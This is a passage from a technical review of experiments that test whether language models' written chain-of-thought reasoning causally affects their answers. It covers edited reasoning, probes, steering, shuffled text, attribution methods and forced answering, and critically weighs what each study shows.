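The boundary between the first two columns is unreliable. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries without comment ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations by hand found that the judge had counted too many open corrections. The last column is more reliable, though probably too high for BBH. In a random sample, the rate of followed errors based on the human labels was 24% on BBH, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

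Jia and Mu conclude that on easy problems the written reasoning is decorative. They argue that a model forced to continue from the altered step cannot start over from the question. But the question is still in the prompt, and Mistral Large did start over in a very similar test. The 94.5% on GSM8K shows that the model did not depend on the altered step, but it may still have depended on the correct steps it wrote afterwards.

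Whether the model wrote the solution itself may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B followed the error in 12% of Jia and Mu's GSM8K tests, where it was continuing its own solution, but lost 35 points in the other study, where it was completing a solution from the dataset. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation for the different results.

Planted errors may also provoke behavior that is otherwise rare. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for cases where a model silently corrects its own earlier error. The search found such cases only on questions that the models had probably seen in training. One remedy is resampling, in which the model writes the replacement text itself.

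### An answer formed before the reasoning

When the reasoning is removed, the model has no mistake to repair. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared removing the reasoning with supplying a misleading argument in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether an action is socially acceptable.

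For each model and task, the study used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. One test replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 slightly edited the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The table gives the share of answers that changed, with models ordered from least to most affected.

| Task | Ellipsis | Argument for the wrong answer |
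|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, the models usually gave the same answers without their reasoning, but often followed the reasoning when it was wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B changed 6% of its answers when the reasoning was missing and 78% when it was misleading. Removing the text alone would not have revealed this influence.

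The 52% in the ellipsis column comes from Gemma 2 9B and is suspiciously high. This model gets 78% of the sports questions right in an ordinary no-CoT test, so removing the reasoning should eliminate at most about a quarter of its correct answers. The ellipsis itself probably interfered with the model's answers.

Cox and colleagues then looked for the answer inside the models before any reasoning existed. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". At each layer, they averaged the vectors of questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

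w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A "yes" should be more likely the more closely a new question's vector points in the direction of w. The AUC measures how well this holds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social acceptability in every model, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

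On the anachronism questions, w predicted Gemma 2 2B's answers with an AUC of 0.997, though only 77% of those answers were correct. w could not score that high by tracking only the correct answer, so it must also predict most of the model's errors. On this task, the model seems to have settled on its answer before it wrote anything. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, the answer seems to form largely while the model writes.

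To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token the model wrote:

new x = x + α × w

A positive α pushes the answer toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". This steering changed answers more often than adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, especially in the larger models.

Steering often changed the text as well. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. It normally answered no, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the text stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

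The lime example suggests that steering can change the answer even if the text does not cause the change. But the steering also acted on the answer tokens, so it may have pushed the model directly toward "no". In the Messi example, the answer may well have followed from the invented fact. In a sample of 200 steered texts, more than half contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow.

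The result may not carry over to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than an unrelated vector. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning leads such models to work out more of the answer in the text. This is plausible, but they tested only one reasoning model and one method of steering.

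### Shuffled sentences and loose words

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write the reasoning, edited it, and gave the edited text to a second model that could give only an answer. The second model, which may be a copy of the first, cannot write out a correction, so the test measures the direct effect of the text.

The experiments used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The table shows results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MATH-Hard, a set of competition problems without answer options.

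| What the second model receives | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Unedited reasoning | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by about one point on each task. Even shuffling the individual words preserved more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

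The second model might be copying a line such as "therefore the answer is C". Wang and Wei removed all such lines, and accuracy hardly changed. When they removed increasing amounts of text from the end, accuracy fell steadily, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed. Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one also lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only 6 to 8% of the time.

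Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit, so being on topic is not enough. The effect of shuffling also depends on which text is shuffled. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead of the reasoning, the model needed much longer intact stretches of text.

Wang and Wei used activation patching to look for the mechanism. They ran the second model on fully shuffled words and copied in the residual stream from a run with three-word blocks. Copying it in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference between the two runs, while copying it in later layers recovered much less. They conclude that words and short phrases activate knowledge related to the answer, and that the model does not follow the steps as an argument. If it did, the order of the steps should matter, and losing the conclusion should hurt more than losing any other part.

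Either expectation could be wrong. A model can attend to any earlier position, so it can find "3 apples left" wherever that sentence appears. A person could also use the shuffled sentences of a proof, because each one still states a result. Order matters more when the model is writing the reasoning, since each step can build only on the text before it, but this experiment doesn't change how the reasoning is written.

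The steady decline is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each answer depended on one decisive sentence, whose position in the reasoning varied between questions, each answer would fail suddenly when the cut reached that sentence, but the average over many questions would still fall smoothly. Removing the answer lines is also inconclusive, because the reasoning may have stated or implied the result earlier.

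The Wikipedia result is also hard to explain if reasoning helps only by activating relevant knowledge, since a passage on the right topic should activate plenty of it. Unlike the passage, the reasoning comes from a model that has already worked on the problem, so even its shuffled words contain traces of the solution. Word order matters more in mathematics, where an equation such as 3 + 6 = 9 means little once its parts are scattered. On MATH-Hard, the shuffled words kept 41% of the gain in the pairing above, compared with 57% on MMLU-Pro.

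The experiment shows that a model can benefit from finished reasoning without reading the steps in order, but not that the model ignores the steps' content.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

The experiments described so far edit the reasoning of models that learned from meaningful text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) changed the training text instead. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

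The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h is an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. Each training example contained a maze, a log of every cell that A* had added to the list or explored, and the path it found. Because the log follows strict rules, a program can check every line that a model writes.

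One model learned from mazes and paths alone, and a second also received the correct logs. For a third, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs between mazes, so each maze came with its correct path but with the log of a search through a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model without logs found a valid path in 10.0% of cases, the one trained on correct logs in 79.9%, and the one trained on shuffled logs in 83.3%.

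The third model had learned to write a log for a different maze and then solve the one it was given. None of its logs were valid. It solved 11.7% of cave-like mazes unlike those in training, while the model with correct logs solved none. After further training with reinforcement learning, the two models solved 99.5% and 89.6% of the original type of maze, respectively.

Intermediate text can therefore improve a model's answers a great deal without describing the problem, though it is less clear why. The logs are thousands of tokens long, so they may give the model extra positions to compute in, as filler does. Learning to write them may also teach the model something general about grids. Comparing the logs with plain filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

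A second experiment limits how far the result generalizes. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, in the same three ways. The table shows its accuracy on mazes of the type used in training and on a second type with longer corridors.

| Fine-tuning | Same type as in training | Long corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.3% |
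| Swapped logs | 98.0% | 76.6% |

They consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment, since training on swapped logs raises accuracy far above the 1.3% the model scored before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone raises it slightly more. On the mazes where a log made a clear difference, only the correct log helped.

Success with swapped logs doesn't show that a model trained on correct logs ignores their meaning, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. When the model trained from scratch on correct logs found a correct path, its log was fully valid 97.7% of the time. In the other 2.3% of cases it succeeded after an invalid log, but one wrong line makes a log invalid, and the rest of the log may have been useful. Testing whether this model uses its log would require altering the log and seeing whether the path changes. Valmeekam and colleagues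 claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret.

### Text as working memory

Levy and colleagues argue, in a view they call State over Tokens, that a model can depend on its text even if the text explains nothing. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to show how they got there. Similarly, a program for the Catalan numbers could work out two at a time and write down only the second. The program could still use this record, though a reader would find it incomplete. The writer could also use private abbreviations, as the program that adds 10 does.

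Good evidence supports the first idea, that the text stores results and not the work behind them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning had little effect on performance. On multiplication of five-digit numbers, models did even better when a single invented token replaced each intermediate number, though this worked less well on another task with larger numbers. The small drop in performance from shuffling sentences also fits this idea, since a stored result is useful wherever it appears.

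The swapped maze logs are harder to explain as memory. They may store progress on the current maze in an encoding that nobody has deciphered. Otherwise, the benefit must come from the extra positions or from the training.

Levy and colleagues leave open how often the private meaning differs from the public one in ordinary language models. They suggest that pretraining on human text may push models to use words in their usual sense, because inventing a code would be harder and would go against most of what they have learned. The planted errors support this, since GPT-4o-mini read the false 54 as the number 54 and halved it.

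## What do gradients and attribution scores add?

Editing a reasoning text tests one change at a time. Deleting each token of a 5,000-token chain of thought in turn takes 5,000 runs of the model, and deleting each possible pair takes about 12.5 million. Attribution methods score every token's influence on the answer with much less compute, often with one forward and one backward pass through the network. These methods rely on assumptions that real edits don't need, so researchers have to check the scores against real edits.

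### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F be the log-probability of the answer, given the question and the reasoning. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, which is the vector that enters the first layer. The three most common scores build on one another:

- gradient: gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ
- gradient times input: xᵢ · gᵢ
- integrated gradients: IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The gradient has one number for each entry of the embedding, the rate at which F changes when that entry changes slightly. Researchers usually turn these numbers into one score by adding up their absolute values or taking the length of the gradient vector. Gradient times input instead multiplies each entry by its rate and adds the products. If F were linear, this score would equal the drop in F from shrinking the embedding to zero, but neural networks are far from linear.

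Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with the curvature by taking gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and ends at the real input x. At α = 0.5, every embedding is halfway between the two. Summed over all tokens, the terms inside the integral give the rate at which F changes along the path, and adding up a rate of change gives the total change. The scores therefore satisfy

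Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over points on the path. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) uses 50 points and cites earlier work in which 20 to 300 points kept the error to about 5%.

### Two inputs that do the same job

A gradient alone can mislead. Suppose F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. Deleting one input, by setting it to its baseline, leaves a sum of 1 and F unchanged, but deleting both lowers F to 0.

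On the path from the baseline, both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. The gradient of F with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches one half, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input, and the two scores add up to the total change in F, which is 1.

Reasoning often repeats information, for example when a model works out that 63 eggs are left and then checks the result. Either sentence alone may be enough to produce the answer. If so, gradients and single deletions give both sentences scores near zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores its reasoning. *GrAInS* (2025) identifies this problem, called saturation, as a weakness of plain gradients. It compares several gradient methods for choosing which tokens to use when steering a model and finds integrated gradients the most reliable.

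But integrated gradients can give the same scores for functions that depend on their inputs in different ways. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂ instead, so that both inputs are necessary. Along the path, the gradient for each input is α, which again integrates to 0.5.

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in F when one input is deleted | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in F when both are deleted | 1 | 1 |
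| Integrated gradient for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients give two sentences that duplicate each other the same scores as two sentences that are both necessary for the answer. A high score means that a step contributes to the combined effect, but only deleting the step can show whether the model needs it.

The shares also depend on the path. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, F reaches its cap on the first leg, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The total stays the same because it is the difference between F's outputs at the start and end of the path. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls the summed scores an exact decomposition of the causal effect of inserting the prompt. The scores do add up to that effect, but how they divide it among the tokens is a convention.

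### What counts as a blank token?

The sum also depends on the baseline, and ordinary language models have no natural one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in text hidden behind a mask token, so the mask represents missing information. A model that writes from left to right encounters nothing similar in training, so an embedding of zeros or a padding token may disrupt its processing instead of just removing information. The points along the path are even less like its training inputs, because an embedding halfway between "72" and a blank does not belong to any word.

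Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid the halfway points. They run the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the token that marks the end of a text. For each operation inside the network, they then compare its input a and output h in the two runs. Ordinary backpropagation would use the slope of the operation at the original input. They use the slope of the line between the two runs instead:

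slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

In the example with the cap, the sum goes from 0 to 2 while F goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so it gets a score of 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores but needs intermediate points. When an operation multiplies two quantities that both changed, the method splits the joint part of the change equally between them. The scores again add up to the measured difference, and a negative score marks a token that made the response less likely. A prompt full of end-of-text tokens is still unusual input, so this method only reduces the baseline problem.

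### Why the gradient misses what the model would have written

All of these scores hold the written text fixed, so they measure a direct effect. In the egg problem, where the model writes "72 eggs" and then "63 are left", the gradient for "72" will be small if the answer just copies the 63.

The gradient leaves out the first sentence's influence on which words appear in the second, because the model picks each token from a list of probabilities. A tiny change in the embedding of "72" shifts those probabilities slightly, but the chosen token stays "63". A larger change could make the model write "73", but the output would jump from one token to the other, which gives no useful slope. The gradient does include influence that travels through the internal states of later positions.

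Wang and colleagues argue that deleting a segment of reasoning underestimates its influence because the later text stays intact, and that integrated gradients also capture indirect influence. They are right when segments repeat the same content, because the path to the baseline fades out all the segments together. But neither method lets the model rewrite the later text, so the scores leave out an early idea's effect on which solution the model writes.

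One partial remedy is to trace influence in several hops. As *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains, a token can affect the final output through tokens that the model generates in between. FlashTrace, the method in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), first attributes the output to earlier text, then attributes any reasoning tokens that received credit to the text before them. In the egg problem, the answer leads back to "63 are left" and from there to "72". Even one such hop improved the method's results in deletion tests. But each hop is still a direct effect within the text as written, so the chain shows what supported these words but not what the model would have written instead.

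Policy gradients, a tool from reinforcement learning, handle the sampling itself. Any one token on the page changes in jumps, but the probability of writing a given text changes smoothly. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and h is some internal quantity, then

∂E[R]/∂h = E[R × ∂ ln P(text)/∂h]

where E is the average over many texts that the model writes. This includes effects on later wording, though only for small changes in h, and the estimate is noisy unless the average covers many texts. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) combines the idea with integrated gradients to score internal components of a model, not individual words.

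### Deleting the tokens with high scores

An attribution score becomes causal evidence when deleting high-scoring tokens changes the answer more than deleting the same number of random tokens. Without the random comparison, accuracy may drop only because the model performs badly on damaged text. Deleting several high-scoring tokens at once also helps to find tokens that carry the same information, which single deletions miss.

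In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) reversed this comparison by deleting the lowest-scoring steps first. If the scores are right, more of those steps should be dispensable. They tested five open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems. They kept only problems that the model solved with reasoning and failed in at least four of five attempts without it. They also removed every sentence that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, because a model could copy from such a sentence.

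To score a step, they took the gradient of each later step's probabilities with respect to the step's embeddings. They worked backward from the last step, keeping the steps that influenced it, then the steps that influenced those, and so on. Then they tried deleting the kept steps one by one, starting with the lowest score. They accepted a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably natural for it to write. This left a short core of reasoning that the answer needs.

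The core was 18 to 31% of the original steps with gradient scores and 22 to 33% with a random order of deletion, depending on the model and the problem set. The gradient order gave a smaller core in nine of ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and a larger one for OLMo-3-7B on one of the problem sets. Gradients therefore contain some information about which steps matter, but only a little more than a random order provides when the experimenter checks every deletion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, the core was 31 to 43%, larger than with a random order in all ten comparisons, so steps that look important to a reader are evidently not always necessary.

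Liang and colleagues tested their attribution scores by masking prompt tokens and measuring how the probability of the whole response changed. With Qwen3-8B, their method had the best result of the seven compared on 10 of 13 tasks. On math problems it scored 0.23, where lower is better, and the other six methods scored 0.35 to 0.39. None of the seven was a random ranking, so the comparison doesn't show how far their method is ahead of chance. The test also held the response fixed and measured the prompt's influence on the reasoning and answer together, not the reasoning's influence on the answer.

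### Learning the scores from deletions

Another approach is to fit the scores from the start to the results of deletions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does this with attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. A plain average of these weights across a model's attention heads (the separate attention units within each layer) is an unreliable guide to influence, because only some heads track what the model is using. In an example about football scores, one head attended to the three field-goal distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated words.

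Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers made 32 versions in which each token had a 50% chance of being hidden, and recorded how likely the original response was in each version. They then fitted one coefficient θ for each head h in each layer ℓ, so that the scores predict the effects of these deletions:

score of a source = Σ θ(ℓ, h) × attention from the response to that source

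A source can be a single token or a sentence. Training takes 64,000 forward passes, but the coefficients then also work on new text, where scoring is more than twice as fast as a single forward pass.

Random deletions handle duplicates better than single deletions. In the example with the cap, F is always 1 when x₁ is present. When x₁ is missing, F is 1 if x₂ is present and 0 if it is not, for an average of 0.5. The average effect of x₁ is therefore 0.5, although deleting x₁ alone does not change F.

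For what they call thought attribution, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and asked which parts of its reasoning and context influenced each sentence of its final response. The questions came from DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage, and from a survey of opinions on world affairs. The team used two tests:

- the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the five sources with the highest scores
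- the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions

AT2 beat both the gradient and the plain average of attention on these tests. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many deletions of each new text, which takes far more computation. AT2 has better causal support than most gradient scores because it predicts the effects of deletions it was not trained on. But all of these tests keep the response fixed, so the scores again describe direct effects. To find out how deleting a thought would change the rest of the reasoning, an experimenter has to let the model regenerate what follows, as resampling does.

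### What happens to the question when a model reasons

An early study shows that gradients are easy to misread. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) expected that a model would focus more on the important words of a question when it reasoned. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two smaller models on four sets of 50 questions. They marked the relevant words in each question by hand, such as the numbers in a math problem or "flip" in a coin problem. They then used four gradient-based scores to compute how much these words influenced the answer token.

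Contrary to what Wu and colleagues expected, the relevant words had lower scores with a chain of thought, on every dataset and with every method. They suggest that the influence is diluted because it is spread over more text. The difference between direct and total effects could also explain the result. If the model has already used the numbers in the question to write "9 apples", the answer can come from that line. The direct effect of the question then falls even if its total effect stays the same. In that case, a lower score would be a sign that the answer depends partly on the written reasoning.

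The scores were also more stable with a chain of thought. Rewording a GSM8K question changed them drastically when the model answered directly, but they stayed about the same when it used a chain of thought. They also varied less across 20 randomly sampled responses to the same question. Wu and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but smaller scores also tend to vary less in absolute terms, which may explain part of the effect.

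These results cannot explain why reasoning improves answers, because reasoning mostly did not improve them in these models. The exception was classifying film reviews, where accuracy rose from 50% to 64%, or seven more correct answers out of 50.

### Fifteen words instead of an explanation

Researchers can also use attribution scores to select text for training. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) studied distillation, in which a small model learns from text written by a larger one. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B wrote a short explanation, or rationale, of each correct answer. Three small models then trained on the answers and rationales.

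To find the important words, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the rationale before the answer and computed the integrated gradient of the answer for each rationale token. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens in each rationale, out of an average of 36. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy after training on different versions of the text.

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
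|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer, then top 15 tokens | 71.3% | 74.9% | 71.3% |
| Answer, then top 15 tokens, shuffled | 71.2% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Answer, then words chosen by people | not tested | not tested | 67.1% |
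| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8% | 60.0% | 59.9% |

The 15 tokens, in any order, worked as well as the full rationale, and the results for the other two small models were similar. Words that merely resembled the answer did not help, so the tokens have to contain information about how the question and the answer are connected.

The experiment's best results came from putting the rationale after the answer. A model trained this way gives its answer first, so no reasoning text can influence that answer. The rationale must have helped by changing the model's weights during training. When the rationale came first and the model had to write it before answering, word order mattered a great deal. The experiment therefore does not show that only 15 tokens of a chain of thought matter.

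The evidence that integrated gradients chose the right tokens is also incomplete, because no test used 15 random tokens. In a related test, Wadhwa and colleagues masked random parts of a rationale that followed the answer, and some of the benefit remained until they masked more than 60%. Keeping 15 of 36 tokens removes about 59%, so a random selection might also have helped. The words people chose did worse than the top 15 tokens, but there were also fewer of them.

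### Which segments get the credit?

Wang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to much longer reasoning, written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems. They divided each text wherever a new paragraph began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". For a segment S with N tokens, they then computed two numbers:

- strength = Σ|IG| / √N
- consistency = |ΣIG| / Σ|IG|

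Suppose a segment has four tokens with scores of 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The absolute values add up to 0.8, so the strength is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The signed scores add up to 0.4, so the consistency is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A consistency of 1 means that all the tokens push toward the correct answer or all push away from it. Strength uses absolute values because a failed attempt can lower the probability of the correct answer and still be useful for what follows.

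In both correct and incorrect solutions, 30 to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Length explains part of this. If two segments have the same average score per token but one is four times as long, dividing by the square root of the token count still leaves the longer one with twice the strength. The segments that Wang and colleagues finally classed as important made up about 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens.

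They class a segment as important if its strength is high and its consistency is moderate, because very consistent segments often just restate a result. By this standard, 40% of the important segments came after the model had first reached the correct answer. Duplicates are most likely at that stage, and integrated gradients give credit to a check even if deleting it would change nothing. These segments therefore contributed to the model's confidence, but the model may not have needed them.

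To test the scores causally, the team added the segments one at a time and forced the model to answer after each. Segments classed as important raised the model's confidence in the correct answer more than the others did. This supports the scores, since forced answering is a real intervention. However, it measures what a segment adds to the text before it, not the effect of removing it.

The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict only some of the segments while it still read the whole text. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks, measured over repeated random samples, was 51.7% with the important segments, 50.8% with random ones and 50.9% with all of them. The right comparison is with random segments, and the gain over them was less than a point. When the model wrote one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token, the gain over random segments was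 1.8 points, but this figure is less reliable. Compared with training on all segments, training on the important ones led the model to solve four more of the 30 problems on one competition set and four fewer of the 40 on another. Cutting the unimportant segments out of the training text altogether lowered accuracy, either because they were of some use to the model or because the gaps did harm.

### Why "therefore" can have a large gradient

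*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) seems to show that connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" matter most, but it uses gradients for a different purpose, to improve answers without retraining the model. The method adds the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the question and takes that sentence's vectors, called latent states, from a middle layer. It then adjusts them so that the model's answers score better with a verifier.

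For each token the model wrote, Yu and colleagues computed how strongly its log-probability depended on the latent states z. They sorted the tokens into formatting, connectors, content words, answer markers and the answer itself. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, connectors had the largest gradients on all three benchmarks. The two quantities are easy to confuse:

- gradient in this study: ∂ ln P(written token) / ∂z
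- gradient for the influence of a token on the answer: ∂ ln P(answer) / ∂x(written token)

The first measure shows which words respond most to the latent states, and the second shows which words the answer responds to. A connector could score high on the first and zero on the second.

Connectors may also have large gradients only because several next tokens were plausible at that point. If a token has probability p, the derivative of ln p with respect to the token's own raw score, before conversion to a probability, is 1 − p. After "3 + 6 =", the model may give "9" a probability of 0.99, so the derivative is 0.01. At the start of a sentence, "therefore", "but" and "so" may all be plausible, and a token with a probability of 0.3 has a derivative of 0.7. The choice of connector could still affect the rest of the solution, but testing this would require changing the connector and letting the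 model continue.

### Patching from reasoning into no reasoning

Activation patching can test the role of a model's internal activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) copied activations from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which solved 21 of 32 simple math word problems with a chain of thought and 10 without.

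In the run with reasoning, they saved the output of every attention head at every reasoning token. In the run without reasoning, they replaced one head's output just after "The answer is" and looked at the model's next-token prediction. Replacing one head at a time had no meaningful effect. They then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, found the three best heads for each group, and replaced the outputs of all these heads together.

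One of their measures was the overall difference between the patched prediction and the prediction after real reasoning. The other uses the margin M, the lead of the correct token's score over that of its strongest rival:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(no CoT)) / (M(CoT) − M(no CoT))

If the margin is −1 without reasoning, 3 with reasoning and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the difference. On both measures, patching moved the no-CoT run toward the run with reasoning. Random activations did not have this effect. Activations from reasoning about a different problem had a weaker but noticeable effect.

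So the activations this model computes while writing its reasoning can influence its answer even when the text is absent. It is less clear what information they carry. Activations from the same problem may contain the result, which the model has already written or is about to write. Activations from a different problem could contain the right numbers only by coincidence, so their effect may come from something more general, such as information about what kind of answer should follow.

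Dura and colleagues also switched off the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. With a chain of thought, the model solved none of the 32 problems when the heads picked by the first measure were off, compared with 12 when the same number of random heads were off. But switching off the selected heads also reduced the number of problems solved without a chain of thought from 10 to 4, and the number of bare equations solved from 11 to 3. The heads are therefore not specific to reasoning in text. Some of the damage may also come from picking heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, because switching off heads chosen by their response to random activations left only 4 or 9 problems solved with a chain of thought, depending on the measure.

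The researchers could learn more from the patched runs by also checking whether the model gives the other problem's answer, as Brauer and colleagues did when they moved the contents of dots between problems. If activations from the reasoning about a problem whose answer is 12 make the model more likely to answer 12 to a different question, they carry that result. If they only make the model more likely to produce some number, they carry little more than the format.

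## Which parts of the reasoning carry the effect?

Attribution methods score text the model has already finished. Researchers can also stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer, which shows when the answer forms.

### Stopping after each sentence

In forced answering, an experimenter cuts the reasoning off at some point, closes the thinking block and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" for the model to complete. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test worked this way. Repeating the cut after each sentence produces a curve from the no-CoT condition to the full reasoning.

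Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measured three points on this curve for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. Of the problems the model solved with its full reasoning, it still solved over 90% when given only the first 75% of that reasoning, about three-quarters when given the first 50%, and nearly half when given the first 25%. They conclude that later steps contribute little, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers without the second half of its reasoning. They also didn't test the model with no reasoning at all, so some of the problems it solved with the first 25% may not have needed any.

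On grade-school math problems, accuracy starts near zero and rises as reasoning steps are added. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% with the full solution. This model clearly had not reached its answers before the first step. These figures are averages, however, and on any single problem the answer may appear all at once.

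### A sudden rise in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked at individual curves. They tested three open-weight reasoning models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on two sets of competition math problems, logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). After each sentence of reasoning, they recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence p, the probability of the answer's first token.

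They count an answer as a guess only if the confidence is above a threshold. The threshold lies midway between the confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and with all of it, pₙ:

τ = p₀ + ½ × (pₙ − p₀)

In an invented example, a model calculates how many eggs are left when nine out of six dozen break. It first adds the nine by mistake, then corrects this by subtracting. Its confidence is 0.20 without reasoning and 0.96 at the end, so the threshold is 0.58, halfway between the two.

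| Sentences read | Forced answer | Confidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.20 | No guess |
| 1 | 72 | 0.30 | No guess |
| 2 | 81 | 0.62 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | 81 | 0.40 | No guess |
| 4 | 63 | 0.93 | Final guess |
| 5 | 63 | 0.95 | Final guess |
| 6 | 63 | 0.96 | Final guess |

A guess that matches the answer after the full reasoning is called a final guess, and one that doesn't is called a mid-guess. The commitment point is the sentence where confidence rises the most, which here is the fourth, with a rise of 0.53.

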